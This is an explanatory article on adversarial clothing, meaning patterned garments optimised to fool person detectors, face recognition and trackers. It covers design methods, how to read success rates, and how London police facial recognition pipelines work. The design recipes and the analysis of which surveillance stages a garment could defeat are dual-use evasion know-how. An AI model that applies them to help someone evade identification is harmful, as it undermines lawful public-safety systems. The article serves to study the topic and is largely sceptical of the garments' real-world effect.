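# Adversarial clothing against real surveillance systems: from laboratory tests to deployed cameras

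## What is an adversarial garment, and how is one designed?

An adversarial garment is a piece of clothing with a printed or knitted pattern that makes image-recognition software err about the person wearing it. A computer designs this pattern, called an adversarial pattern, beforehand by testing versions of it against such software. The usual aim is a miss, in which the software fails to detect a person whom a guard can see in the same footage. A small adversarial pattern, about the size of a chest print, is called a patch, while a garment carries a pattern over the body. The evader is the person who wears the garment to avoid automated detection or identification.

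Researchers began printing these patterns on shirts in 2019, and a few online shops and one Italian fashion label have sold them since. In the typical experiment, the designer downloads a detection model, tunes a pattern against it, and counts how often that same model misses the wearer. A police force, shop or transit agency (the operator) instead runs a commercial product with cameras, settings and software that the evader has never seen. The main question about these clothes is how much of their success against a known model carries over to a deployed system.

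### How a detector finds a person

Most adversarial clothing is designed to fool a person detector, a model that draws a box around each person in an image and gives each box a confidence score. *You Only Look Once* (Redmon, Divvala and colleagues, 2015) introduced YOLO, the best-known family of detectors. The original network divides the picture into a seven-by-seven grid, and each cell proposes two boxes, so every picture gets 98 proposals. Training pushes a box's score towards zero where there is no object, and otherwise towards the degree of overlap between the proposed box and the true one.

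The software then discards every box with a score below the confidence threshold, which the operator or vendor sets. To remove duplicates, it keeps only the highest-scoring box wherever several of the remaining boxes overlap. This step is called non-maximum suppression.

Later detectors propose far more boxes. YOLOv2, a frequent target of the early clothing studies, divides the image into cells 32 pixels wide and makes five proposals per cell, so an image of 640 by 640 pixels yields 20 × 20 × 5 = 2,000. *Ultralytics YOLO26* (Jocher, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes the current version, which has a dense output with 8,400 candidates, which it merges in the old way, and a default output that returns at most 300 boxes and needs no merging. The paper adds that most YOLO detectors still merge boxes, and that the family is the most widely deployed real-time detector in industry. Jocher, Qiu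 and colleagues work for the company that publishes it, but its popularity is real enough to explain why garment designers keep choosing it. Two-stage detectors such as Faster R-CNN use one network to propose regions and another to classify their contents, but they too begin from a large pool of candidate boxes.

A person is hard to hide because that pool is so large. If a pattern lowers the score of the best box on the wearer's body from 0.9 to 0.1, the threshold removes that box, but a neighbouring box a few pixels to the left may still score 0.85 and become the detection instead. *Making an Invisibility Cloak* (Wu, Lim and colleagues, 2019) gives this as the reason detectors are so much harder to defeat than classifiers, which produce a single answer per image. A garment has to push every box that overlaps the body below the threshold at once. This remains difficult without the merging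 step, since any one of the 300 remaining boxes that lands on the wearer with a high enough score is a detection.

### The design loop

The procedure resembles training a neural network on a fixed set of pictures, except that it adjusts the pattern's pixels instead of the network's weights.

Wu and colleagues took 10,000 photographs of people from COCO, a standard research collection of everyday scenes. Their pattern began as a rectangle of random noise, 250 by 150 pixels, roughly the proportions of a torso. At each step they ran the detector on a batch of photographs to locate the people, pasted a rescaled copy of the pattern over each person, and ran the detector again. They used the new scores to calculate a loss, a single number that measures how far the pattern is from the goal. Every operation is differentiable, so backpropagation (the calculus that also trains neural networks) gives,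 for each pixel, the direction of change that would lower the loss. The optimiser adjusted all the pixels in those directions, and the process repeated.

Their loss is

$$L_{\text{obj}}(P)=\mathbb{E}_{\theta,I}\sum_i \max\{S_i(R_\theta(I,P))+1,\;0\}^2$$

$P$ is the pattern, $I$ is a photograph, and $R_\theta(I,P)$ is the photograph with the pattern pasted in under some random distortion $\theta$. $S_i$ is the score of the $i$-th candidate box, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over photographs and distortions. On Wu and colleagues' scale, a positive score means that a person overlaps the box and a negative score means that nobody does. A box at 0.5 therefore adds (0.5 + 1)² = 2.25 to the loss, a box at −0.9 adds only 0.01, and a box at −3 adds nothing. As a result, the optimiser works to lower the scores of boxes above the cut-off or close to it, and boxes already far below have no influence.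 The sum runs over all the boxes, so it also covers the spare box a few pixels to the left.

Other designers do this more crudely. *Fooling automated surveillance cameras* (Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé, 2019) used only the highest score in the image as its loss; once that score falls, another becomes the highest and the next steps lower that one. YOLOv2 gives each box an objectness score, for whether it contains anything, and class scores, for what it contains. Lowering the "person" class score tended to make the detector assign the person to another class, and lowering the product of that score and objectness produced one pattern that looked like a teddy bear. Lowering objectness alone hid people best. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (Bagley, Meakin and colleagues, 2025) built on this pipeline and kept YOLOv2 as the target to allow comparison with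 older results.

### Making the pattern survive outside the computer

A pattern straight from this loop often fails once it is printed. *Accessorize to a Crime* (Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues, 2016) measured the problem for face recognition. When the optimiser could alter any pixel of a face, it defeated the model by shifting each pixel by an average of only 1.7 units. Printing and scanning a pattern shifted its pixels by an average of 22.9 units, which would drown out such a subtle signal. Physical patterns are therefore large and visible, and designers usually extend the loss in up to three ways.

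Designers average over random transformations so that a pattern keeps working when the viewpoint changes. *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues, 2017) notes that a pattern optimised for one exact view loses its effect after small changes of angle or light. The paper's method, expectation over transformation, optimises the average result over many random views. At each step the computer draws new rotations, sizes, brightness levels and camera noise, applies them to the pattern, and follows the average gradient. The team used this method to 3D-print a toy turtle that an image classifier labelled a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs from varied viewpoints, and a turtle in two. In the loss of Wu and colleagues, the subscript $\theta$ marks this averaging. A wider range of conditions generally requires a larger change to the object. The method also depends on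 the designer's guess about how the pattern will be distorted in use. Thys and colleagues allowed for rotations of up to 20 degrees each way, which suits a flat piece of cardboard better than a shirt on a walking body.

The smoothness penalty, or total variation, adds up the colour differences between neighbouring pixels:

$$TV(P)=\sum_{\text{pixels}}\sqrt{h^2+v^2}$$

For each pixel, $h$ is the difference in colour from the next pixel along the row and $v$ the difference from the next one down the column. The total is high for a noisy pattern and low for one made of soft blotches. Sharif and colleagues included this penalty because cameras are unlikely to capture extreme jumps between adjacent pixels, so a design that relies on them would lose them when filmed. Wu and colleagues give a different reason. Their pasting step shrinks the pattern, so some of its pixels hardly ever reach the detector,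 and without the penalty the optimiser would rarely adjust them. They minimise $L_{\text{obj}}(P)+\gamma\,TV(P)$, where the weight $\gamma$ is small enough that the penalty doesn't visibly distort the pattern.

A printability penalty keeps the pattern close to colours that a printer can reproduce, because printers cover only part of the range that a screen can show. Sharif and colleagues printed a palette covering a fifth of the digital colour space, photographed it, and reduced the result to 30 colours. Their non-printability score rises as the pattern's colours move away from those 30. This penalty is the least necessary of the additions, and Wu and colleagues do not include one in their loss. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial T-shirt! Evading Person Detectors in A Physical World*, found the penalty's weight hard to set and replaced the penalty with a fitted formula that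 predicts how each screen colour will look in print. *Physically Realistic Sequence-Level Adversarial Clothing for Robust Human-Detection Evasion* (2025) restricts the texture to printable colours from the start.

### What the designer knows about the target

Computing the gradients for this loop requires a copy of the model. If the designer has the target model's weights, the setting is called white-box. Otherwise it is black-box, and the designer has to build the pattern on a substitute, called a surrogate model, and hope that it also works on the target. How well it does so is called its transferability.

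Designers can try to improve their odds by training on several surrogates. In *Adversarial Patch* (2017), Brown, Mané and colleagues optimised one patch on four image classifiers at once, then tested it on a fifth they had not used in the design. One version of Wu and colleagues' loss similarly sums over several detectors. An evader facing a commercial camera is in the black-box position by default, and may not even know what kind of detector is running.

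### How to read a success rate

The attack success rate is the share of frames or trials in which the wearer goes undetected at a stated threshold. It can depend heavily on that threshold. In an invented example, a camera records ten frames of someone in an adversarial shirt, and the highest-scoring box on the wearer in each frame gets 0.05, 0.12, 0.18, 0.22, 0.28, 0.33, 0.37, 0.45, 0.58 and 0.71. With the threshold at 0.5, the wearer goes undetected in eight of the ten frames, so the designer can report a success rate of 80%. For the same shirt and video, the rate is 50% at a threshold of 0.3 and 30% at 0.2. A lower threshold causes more false alarms from coat stands and shadows, but the operator chooses the threshold, and the evader does not learn what it is.

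Thys and colleagues state their threshold, 0.4, and explain how they arrived at it. At that setting their best patch, which they pasted digitally into test photographs, cut the share of people whom YOLOv2 found from 100% to about 26%. (The 100% is true by construction, since they used the detector's own output on the clean pictures as the answer key.)

A strict confidence threshold makes it harder to pass for somebody else, though it helps a person who only wants to avoid recognition. One of the researchers on the Sharif team wore printed glasses that led a face recogniser to identify him as the actress Milla Jovovich in 87.87% of images. That share fell to 48.48% when the system had to reach a minimum confidence before naming anyone.

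To avoid choosing a threshold, many papers report average precision (AP), which summarizes a detector's accuracy across all thresholds on a scale from 0 to 100. It combines precision, the share of the detector's boxes that are right, with recall, the share of the people present that it finds. A lower AP means a stronger attack. However, AP can overstate how well a garment hides its wearer. When Wu and colleagues photographed people in their adversarial shirts, the damage looked greater in AP than in success rates, because the detector often drew several fragmentary boxes on a person it had found. AP counts those fragments as errors, but they would still alert an operator who wants to know whether somebody is in the room. Wu and colleagues classed a box that covers less than half of the person separately, as a "partial success", and a reader of any headline figure should check how the study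 counted such cases.

Some of the effect may also be unrelated to the design, because a patch covers part of the body and detectors tend to identify a partly hidden body with less confidence. A control garment tests for this by using a plain or random pattern of the same size, in the same place, under the same conditions. In the digital tests by Wu and colleagues, YOLOv2 reached an AP of 63.6 on people without any patch. A plain grey rectangle reduced this to 48.0, random noise to 52.0, and the pattern optimised against YOLOv2 to 10.7. The grey rectangle therefore accounts for nearly 16 of the 53 points lost, which a study without a control would have credited to the pattern. They also tried a crop from a Seurat painting that looks rather like the optimised pattern, which reduced AP to 43.4, only slightly lower than grey did. With printed posters, they tested the optimised pattern upside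 down, and it performed poorly. Because the upside-down pattern has the same colours, shapes and area, its failure suggests that the optimised pattern exploits something specific in what the detector has learned, rather than working simply because it is visually busy.

Studies of adversarial clothing still normally use controls. *Physical Adversarial Clothing Evades Visible-Thermal Detectors via Non-Overlapping RGB-T Pattern* (2026), for instance, compares its garments with ordinary clothes and with clothes in a random pattern.

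### From eyeglass frames to knitwear

People designed by hand ways to confuse cameras before they used optimisation to do it. The CV Dazzle project used asymmetric make-up and hair to break up the features that face detectors look for. In *Physical Adversarial Attacks for Surveillance*, Nguyen, Fernando and colleagues (2023) survey such designs, including masks, LED glasses and a scarf with 1,200 ghostly faces, and judge that they work only against simple detectors.

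Sharif and colleagues used optimisation to design eyeglass frames that a person could wear to evade face recognition. A pair cost about 22 cents to print. Three of the researchers wore them, and each escaped recognition in at least 80% of images, although one needed larger frames. These were white-box attacks, tested in a room without exterior windows, and each design was made for one person's face. A year later, Brown and colleagues created a sticker that worked in any scene. Placed beside a banana, it changed a classifier's output from "banana" at 97% confidence to "toaster" at 99%. They suggested that others could download and print such a patch.

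Thys and colleagues then targeted people, who vary in shape, pose and dress far more than the stop signs used in earlier work on detectors. Their patch was a piece of cardboard about 40 cm square, held in front of the body. It worked quite well on film if the person held it in the right place, but it did not transfer well to detectors with a very different architecture, such as Faster R-CNN. They predicted that a good simulation of clothing would make it possible to put the patch on a T-shirt. Xu and colleagues and Wu and colleagues both made shirts before the end of that year, and Xu's group used a model of how cloth deforms as the wearer moves.

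A print on the chest works poorly when a camera views the wearer from the side. In *Adversarial Texture for Fooling Person Detectors in the Physical World*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2022) designed a repeating texture in which any crop is meant to work by itself, and had T-shirts, skirts and dresses made from the cloth. Because these clothes were conspicuous, Hu, Chu and colleagues (2023), in *Physically Realizable Natural-Looking Clothing Textures Evade Person Detectors via 3D Modeling*, made the texture resemble ordinary camouflage. In *AdvTiles*, Wang, Long and colleagues (2026), some of them at the Chinese Academy of Military Science, assemble similar camouflage from small tiles that the optimiser can adjust one by one.

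Adversarial patterns were soon sold on clothing. Nguyen and colleagues found Wu and colleagues' pattern on T-shirts for sale online. The best-known label is Cap_able, which the designer Rachele Didero founded in 2021. She ran her first experiments in January 2020 and patented the fabric jointly with her university a year later, according to Politecnico di Milano's *Biometric data, be careful when showing your face online*. Cap_able's knitted patterns contain shapes that a detector may label as dogs, zebras or giraffes. Didero told The Record's *Facial recognition's latest foe* that the clothes succeed about 60% of the time against YOLO. Press coverage usually presents them as a defence against facial recognition, but YOLO is an object detector, and failing to detect a person's body is different from misidentifying a face. In Domus' *A fashion brand wants to make you invisible to AI surveillance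 systems* (2026), Didero gives the garments a more modest aim than invisibility, describing them as a way "to make a problem visible".

YOLO is also software that anyone can download and test against as often as they like. In 2017, Brown and colleagues had already tried their printed sticker on a system they had not designed it for, another developer's phone app called Demitasse. The sticker had some effect, but only when it filled a significant part of the picture.

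## Which stage of a surveillance system does it attack?

A garment that defeats YOLO defeats only one program, while a deployed system runs several. The surveillance pipeline is the series of steps from the camera to a decision: capture, detection, tracking, identification or search, storage and human review. How much an evader gains from a missed detection depends on where in the pipeline it happens and whether the later steps need that detection.

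London's Metropolitan Police (the Met) has published how one such pipeline, its live facial recognition system, works. Cameras on vans or lampposts scan the faces of people walking past, and software compares them with a watchlist of people the police are looking for. During a six-month pilot in Croydon, south London, more than 470,000 people passed the lamppost cameras and the police made 173 arrests, according to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026).

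### From the camera to the officer

The Metropolitan Police's *Data Protection Impact Assessment* sets out the steps. It is several years old, but two High Court judges, Holgate and Farbey (2026), describe much the same sequence in *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis*, a case about the force's September 2024 policy.

Before each deployment, officers compile a new watchlist, which rarely exceeds a few thousand people. The software turns each photograph on it into a template, a set of numbers representing the facial features.

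The camera films a limited area, called the zone of recognition, and supplies video to every later stage. If a parked lorry blocks its view, the later stages have nothing to analyse.

Face detection looks for faces in the video frames, and the software makes a template of each face it detects. If it misses a face, it has no template to compare and raises no alert, even if the person is wanted. The software can also drop a face after detecting it. The British Transport Police's *Overt Live Facial Recognition Policy* (2026), which covers another force's pilot, explains that the system compares a face only if the image quality is good enough.

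The template step turns the detected face into numbers. An error here doesn't stop the process, but it sends the wrong numbers onward, so that a wanted person no longer resembles their own police photograph or a stranger resembles somebody else's. The comparison step then scores how similar the new template is to those on the watchlist and raises an alert if a score passes a preset threshold. If none does, the system immediately deletes the passer-by's template and blurs the face in the pictures officers see.

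An alert puts the two images in front of an officer, who decides what to do. This check catches some mistakes, but not always in time. In the year to September 2025, the system produced false alerts on ten people, four of whom officers left alone, while deployments led to 962 arrests, according to the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*. In February 2024, the system matched Shaun Thompson, a community volunteer, to a watchlist entry for his brother. Holgate and Farbey record that the officers doubted the match but still questioned him, made him prove his identity, and threatened him with arrest when he declined to give fingerprints. More importantly for an evader, officers can't correct a miss, because it produces no alert.

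This system doesn't follow people from place to place. However, according to the Metropolitan Police assessment, officers can combine it with street CCTV, which may continue to confirm a person's location after an alert.

In this sequence the search starts from a face, and no step depends on a person detector finding a body. A shirt that hides its wearer from YOLO therefore has no obvious stage to attack. The force's description doesn't rule out that the vendor's code uses a body detector internally, but an evader would have no reason to assume that it does.

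### Sorting the wearables

Nguyen and colleagues separate attacks on detection, which aim to make the software miss a person or classify them as another kind of object, from attacks on identification, which aim to make it fail to recognise the wearer or mistake them for someone else. They also count tracking and action recognition as targets, citing an adversarial poster used against a tracker and a flickering LED used against action recognition. The main wearables fit this scheme as follows.

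| Wearable | Stage it attacks | Intended error | What it leaves working |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printed shirts, such as those of Wu and colleagues | Person detection | No box on the wearer | Any face detector that runs separately |
| Cap_able's knitwear | Person detection | A box labelled dog, zebra or giraffe | The same, plus any correct "person" box on the same body |
| Scarf printed with faces | Face detection | Many extra faces | Detection of the real face |
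| Eyeglass frames of Sharif and colleagues | Template and comparison | No match, or a match to another person | Detection and tracking of the body |
| Patch that shifts the box | Tracking | A path that drifts away from the wearer | Face detection |

Decoy faces are a weak defence against a system like London's. The software makes a template of every face it detects, so it can still process the wearer's real face along with the printed ones. The decoys might still do some harm by overloading the system. The British Transport Police policy warns that a busier zone can cause more missed matches and slower processing, but that warning concerns crowds of real people. Faces printed on a scarf would add to the load only if they were good enough to pass the quality check.

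One pair of Sharif and colleagues' glasses let the wearer impersonate someone else, which is more than most evaders need. A wanted person facing a watchlist only has to stop resembling their own photograph, and a convincing imitation of someone else on the list would set off an alert. The most direct form of impersonation uses no optimised pattern. Nguyen and colleagues describe a 3D-printed mask of the artist Leo Selvaggio's face, which sells for $200 and, unlike a shirt, covers the wearer's face.

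### When the shirt leaves the face readable

If a person detector and a face detector both run on the full video frame, an adversarial shirt can erase the box around the wearer's body, but the face detector still finds the face because the print doesn't cover it. The face then goes on to the template and comparison steps. The operator loses the count of people or the outline of a body, but can still identify the wearer by name.

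Security researcher Bill Swearingen discussed a line of adversarial clothing on the Shared Security Podcast episode *Could a Pattern on Your Clothing Fool Facial Recognition?*, after raising more than $130,000 for it on Kickstarter. The episode's title, which comes from his talk at the 2026 Black Hat conference, mentions only facial recognition, but the show notes treat person detection and facial recognition as different problems.

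Other systems look for the body first. *InvisibiliTee* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), a study of a printed T-shirt, describes person detection as a critical step in tracking systems because the detector's boxes determine how the software crops people from the picture. In such a design, later steps such as face comparison or behaviour analysis receive the crops instead of the full frame. For as long as the detector misses someone, those steps have no crop to process, and the software does not examine that person's face even if it is in plain view.

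How much an attack on the detector stops depends on how the detector fails. When Li and colleagues pasted their pattern into photographs, the detector drew no box in most of the successful cases. In some others it drew a misplaced or incomplete box, and in one it labelled the wearer a cake. An incomplete box may still contain the head, which is all a face search needs. A wearer labelled a cake still reaches the next step unless that step accepts only crops labelled "person". In one failed case, the wearer's score fell from 0.86 to 0.64, but the detector still found the wearer because the threshold was 0.5.

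An adversarial shirt probably has its best chance against cameras that analyse behaviour, because they can analyse little without detecting a body. The artist Simon Weckert designed one in response to police cameras at Kottbusser Tor, a Berlin subway stop. He fears that their object recognition will report homeless people lying on the ground. *This 'Digital Camouflage' Shirt Confuses AI-Powered Surveillance Cameras* (Koebler, 2026) reports that the box marked "PERSON" vanished whenever Koebler held the shirt in front of himself and returned when he took it away. The demonstration used a camera connected to a large screen, not the police system.

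### How trackers bridge missed frames

A box that vanishes briefly may make no difference, because video analysis software usually includes a tracker, which links the boxes from successive frames into one path per object. *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (Jia, Lu and colleagues, 2019) explains the most common design. The tracker stores an estimate of each object's position and velocity. When a new frame arrives, it predicts each object's current position, pairs that prediction with a detected box that overlaps it, and uses the box to correct the estimate.

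If no box fits, the tracker keeps extrapolating the path for up to $R$ frames before closing it. If the detector finds the object again near the predicted position within that time, the path continues. The tracker opens a new path only after the detector finds an object in $H$ frames in a row, so a shadow that resembles a person for one frame doesn't become a path. Jia and colleagues take twice the frame rate as the recommended setting for $R$ and a fifth of the frame rate for $H$. At 30 frames per second, a path survives a gap of up to two seconds (60 frames), and a new one needs a fifth of a second (6 frames).

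Under those settings, a pattern has to suppress detection in 60 consecutive frames to erase an existing path. Suppressing it in 59 of them, or 98.3%, is not enough, because a single detection renews the path. The team therefore claimed that an attack on detection alone needs a success rate of over 98%, and knew of no attack that had come near that.

A pattern with a 98.3% success rate wouldn't reliably erase a path. If each frame were an independent trial, the pattern would succeed in every frame of a given 60-frame run only about 36% of the time, since $(59/60)^{60}\approx 0.36$. The 98.3% figure also depends heavily on the settings. Jia and colleagues tested a second configuration, with $R=5$ and $H=2$, because real deployments usually use smaller values than the recommended ones. The same reasoning then gives four frames out of five, or 80%, which is much easier to reach.

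The result also comes from driving footage. The team digitally altered 20 clips of road traffic, and the targets were vehicles filmed from a moving car. A tracker with the same rules would bridge gaps in detecting a pedestrian in the same way, but a street camera may use a different frame rate and settings, so the 98% figure can't be assumed to hold there.

Jia and colleagues' attack exploits the tracker's own corrections. Their patch removes the vehicle's true bounding box and produces a similar one slightly to the side. The tracker matches this false box to the existing path and calculates a false velocity from it, so its predictions drift away from the vehicle. When the true box returns, it no longer overlaps the prediction and has to qualify as a new object. Altering three consecutive frames nearly always worked, whereas erasing the box for three frames without replacing it worked in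 at most about 25% of cases.

On a pedestrian, an attack like this would split one path into two. The software would still detect the person before and after the split, but would not link the two paths. *Tracklet-Switch Adversarial Attack against Pedestrian Multi-Object Tracking Trackers* (2021), which claims to be the first study of attacks on pedestrian trackers, reports better results on standard benchmarks than existing attacks on detection. Those benchmarks are recorded video, and a garment would have to produce the same precisely placed false box while the cloth moves.

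### Fifty frames of a 90% garment

An evader who is already wearing the garment when they enter the camera's view has no track to erase and wants to keep the system from starting one. This is harder than a high per-frame success rate suggests.

Suppose that a garment hides its wearer in 90% of frames, and that the wearer is in view for 50 frames, which is less than two seconds at 30 frames per second. If the frames are independent of one another, the chance of escaping detection in every one of them is

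$$0.9^{50}\approx 0.005$$

or about 0.5%. On average, the detector finds the wearer in five of the 50 frames. If a single detection is enough to alert the operator, or to pass one good crop to a face recogniser, the garment fails on about 199 walks out of 200.

Real frames are not independent. Two frames a thirtieth of a second apart show almost the same pose, distance and light, so a pattern will probably work in both or fail in both. If we crudely treat the 50 frames as five independent blocks of ten, with the same outcome throughout each block, the chance of complete escape is $0.9^5$, or about 59%. In the extreme case, where the pattern either works or fails for the whole walk, it is 90%.

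Runs of failures can also work against the evader. If a pattern works when the wearer faces the camera but fails when they turn sideways, and a bend in the pavement turns everybody sideways for five of the 50 frames in each walk, the garment hides its wearer in 90% of frames but the detector finds them on every walk. With a 90% success rate per frame, the chance of passing the camera undetected could be anywhere from zero to 90%. To narrow that range, a tester has to count complete walks past the camera as well as frames.

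The answer changes again if the system ignores anyone who hasn't yet qualified for a path. If a path requires six detections in a row and frames are independent, someone wearing the 90% garment would almost never qualify, with a chance of about 1 in 25,000 over 50 frames. But a single sideways turn that exposed the wearer for six frames would be enough to start a path. Under this rule, the garment's failures matter only when they are clustered, as they tend to be when a body turns in front of a camera.

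A face search also gives the camera repeated chances. The British Transport Police's *LFR Data Protection Impact Assessment Stage 1* (2026) describes a camera that takes pictures in real time as a person moves through the zone, so someone who looks down for most of the walk may still show their face clearly once.

### The recording and the people who watch it

An adversarial pattern affects how the software interprets a frame, but the camera still records it. According to the Metropolitan Police assessment, the system records video of everyone who passes, and the force deletes it within 31 days unless the rules on police records, criminal evidence or complaints justify keeping it. The system therefore stores video of a wearer who sets off no alert, even though it keeps no biometric template of them.

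Officers can search pictures afterwards with a separate tool, retrospective facial recognition. The images typically come from CCTV, mobile phones or members of the public, according to the Metropolitan Police overview. The force's *MPS RFR Policy Document* divides a search into nine stages. In the third, the software looks for faces in the picture, and if it doesn't find one, the user can select a face by hand. A person can therefore correct the kind of failure that an adversarial pattern is designed to cause. The software then makes a template and ranks stored custody photographs by similarity, and the user judges the candidates.

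Police may still be able to trace an evader who has no custody photograph. For most searches, Metropolitan Police policy also requires a comparison with the "Unsolved Crime Cache", which holds images of people the force has not identified. A match can connect two investigations to the same unknown person before that person is identified. Whoever keeps the footage can also run newer software on it later.

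Human attention is scarcer during a live deployment. The Metropolitan Police assessment claims that facial recognition reduces the number of officers needed to watch a busy CCTV feed, because the software alerts them. If the software misses someone, officers may therefore not notice at the time. This is the real benefit that a pattern could offer against a system it can affect.

Anyone who looks at the screen or the street sees the wearer clearly. Li and colleagues present this as a safeguard against misuse, since such noticeable patterns should discourage people with malicious aims from wearing them. Police officers are present near the cameras at London's deployments, and 100 Met officers are trialling handheld facial recognition, according to the campaign group Big Brother Watch (2026). An officer using a handheld device picks out the person before any software runs.

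## How well do garments work on a moving person, against the detector they were designed for?

Adversarial clothing is most likely to work when the evader knows which detector is running and wears a garment designed against that exact model. In this white-box case, published success rates on real people have risen from 57% in 2020 to more than 90% in 2026, though the test conditions vary a good deal. Much of the difficulty comes from the wearer turning, sitting down and creasing the cloth.

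### Simulating folds

Thys and colleagues used a cardboard patch, which stayed flat. Xu and colleagues wanted a pattern that would still work on a shirt while its wearer walked, so they had to simulate creases when designing it. They filmed people moving in a T-shirt printed with a checkerboard and used software to find up to 128 corners of the squares in each frame. They then measured how far each corner had moved between two frames.

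The corners give the movement of the cloth at only 128 points. A thin-plate spline fills in the rest with a smooth bend that fits those points, much as a thin metal sheet would bend if someone pushed it in a few places. For a point $p$ with coordinates $(\phi,\psi)$, the displacement in one direction is

$$\Delta(p)=a_0+a_1\phi+a_2\psi+\sum_{i=1}^{n}c_i\,U(\lVert \hat p_i-p\rVert),\qquad U(r)=r^2\log r$$

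The first three terms shift, stretch or skew the whole print. The sum adds a local bend around each corner $\hat p_i$, and fitting the coefficients $c_i$ moves each corner to where the camera recorded it. A second formula of the same form covers the other direction. During the design loop, the computer warped the candidate pattern in these ways before pasting it onto the filmed shirt. This warping favoured features that survive creasing.

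The team then printed the pattern on a T-shirt and filmed 24 short videos (928 frames) with an iPhone X, indoors and on a street. Each showed two or three people walking, one of them in the shirt. For comparison, they retrained the patch of Thys and colleagues on their own footage at the same size and printed that too. These are the success rates against YOLOv2 at a threshold of 0.7:

| Design | Digital | Indoors | Outdoors | New places and people | Physical average |
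|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat patch of Thys and colleagues | 24% | 19% | 17% | 17% | 18% |
| New design without the spline | 48% | 39% | 36% | 34% | 37% |
| New design with the spline | 74% | 64% | 47% | 59% | 57% |

The spline accounts for 20 of the 39 points between the new shirt and the old patch. Even with the spline, the shirt did 17 points worse in the real world than on the computer. The threshold also makes the shirt look more effective, because a box that scores 0.69 is discarded. The threshold was realistic in one respect, since the detector still found over 97% of people in ordinary clothes.

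### When the wearer turns

The shirt worked well when its wearer stood within 20 degrees of facing the camera. At 30 degrees its success rate fell sharply, because the body began to hide part of the print. Hu and colleagues called this the segment-missing problem in 2022. The optimiser tunes a patch as a whole, but a camera off to one side captures only part of it.

Tiling the patch all over the cloth, so that some of it is always in view, is only a partial remedy. The camera then sees the right half of one copy next to the left half of another, an arrangement that was not part of the optimisation. In digital tests on YOLOv2, the patch of Thys and colleagues reduced AP from 100 to 35 when fully visible. Random cut-outs from a tiled sheet of the same patch reduced it only to 83, and a texture of random colours reduced it to 96.

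Hu and colleagues therefore tried to make every cut-out work by itself. They trained a neural network to generate texture using only convolutions, which apply the same operation at every position. They then optimised the network's input as one repeating unit, whose right edge continues into its left edge and whose bottom continues into its top. During optimisation, they scored random cut-outs that could straddle any edge. Cut-outs from the finished texture reduced AP to 36, almost as low as with the whole patch.

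The researchers had the cloth made into clothes, and three people aged 21 to 26 turned slowly in front of a camera 2 metres away and 1.38 metres above the ground. Each person was filmed once in a laboratory and once on a brick walkway, which gave 192 frames per garment. When wearers of the T-shirt faced the camera or had their backs to it, they escaped YOLOv2 almost every time, even at the lowest confidence threshold, 0.1. They did worse side-on, because little of the cloth was visible. Garments with more cloth also worked better. Averaged over nine thresholds from 0.1 to 0.9, the success rate was 89% for a dress, 77% for a T-shirt and 29% for a skirt, compared with 9% for a random texture.

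Their 70% result for YOLOv3 depended on resizing the video. That detector has three branches, which look for large, medium and small objects, and the researchers thought that their pattern mainly attacked the medium one. The volunteers appeared too large in the videos for that branch, so the researchers shrank every frame by half before running the detector. An evader can't resize the operator's video, so they would need to know both the model and how large people appear in its input.

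### Clothes designed on a 3D body

A year later, Hu and colleagues replaced the pasted cut-outs with a 3D model of a person in a T-shirt and trousers, which they could render from any side. Simulating folds was again the hard part. A tailor cuts a shirt from flat pieces, and two edges that meet at a seam may lie far apart on the flat layout. If the simulation stretches the layout as one image, colours from the back of the shirt can slide onto the sleeves. The team therefore used two maps of each garment. The first preserves distances, so a printer and a tailor can work from it. The second keeps points that are neighbours on the body next to each other. The simulation warped the second map, then looked up the colours on the first.

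Three actors wore three sewn outfits and turned in front of a camera 3 metres away and 1.55 metres above the ground, both indoors and outdoors. At a threshold of 0.5, the outfit optimised with simulated folds evaded Faster R-CNN in 86% of frames, compared with 19% for the outfit optimised without them and 0% for random camouflage. The first two outfits differed only in whether folds were simulated, so their results are the clearest evidence of how much creasing matters.

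The same paper shows how much partial boxes can inflate a success rate. A detection usually counts only if the detector's box and the true box around the person overlap by at least 0.5, measured as the area they share divided by the total area they cover. If the detector draws a box around only the wearer's head and shoulders, covering 30% of the true box, the overlap is 0.3. This counts as a successful evasion, although an operator would see a box marked "person" on the wearer.

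Hu and colleagues reran their digital tests on Faster R-CNN with stricter rules that counted smaller overlaps as detections. Their 2022 texture succeeded in 99.98% of images under the usual rule, but in 22% when an overlap of 0.1 counted as a detection and only 1.4% when 0.01 did, so the detector had found something on the wearer in nearly every image. The 2023 camouflage did much better, succeeding in 99.5% of images under the usual rule and 95% under the strictest. On real people, the 2022 T-shirt had scored 93% against Faster R-CNN under the usual rule, which is probably much too high for someone trying to avoid being detected at all.

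### Pose, coverage and light

In most of these tests people walked or turned on the spot. Xu and colleagues also filmed other postures from straight ahead, 1 to 2 metres away. Their shirt succeeded in 63% of frames when the wearer ran in place, 53% when crouching and 32% when sitting, which hides more of the print.

*UV-Attack* (2025) tests pose more thoroughly, though in simulation. It builds a digital model of a particular person from a short video and renders that person in new poses. With the pose held fixed, the 2023 camouflage evaded Fast R-CNN, a predecessor of Faster R-CNN, in 97% of images. Across a thousand poses not included in its design, it succeeded in about 26%. The 2022 texture's success rate fell from 23% to 7%. The paper's own design, optimised on many sampled poses, reached 86% in the same test. All these figures use the stricter overlap rule of 0.1.

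The developers of a new method ran this test of its rivals, and they had to adapt the older patterns to their own renderer. However, the fixed-pose figures are close to those Hu and colleagues reported for their own method, which suggests that the older patterns were reconstructed fairly. The sampled poses came partly from a general collection of human postures, so they probably vary more than those of someone walking past a shop. Even so, a drop of 71 points implies that a success rate measured on people who turn slowly with their arms down may not apply to someone who bends to tie a shoe.

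*UV-Attack* also measures how much of the body the pattern must cover. In simulation against a detector of the same family, a pattern on the upper body alone succeeded in 23% of images. Adding the arms raised this to 47%, and adding the thighs as well raised it to 84%. The physical version is therefore a long-sleeved top and trousers. The researchers filmed five people and tuned the texture to the videos. They reported a success rate of 82% against Fast R-CNN at a threshold of 0.5, with coverage and personal tuning that a buyer of a ready-made shirt would not get.

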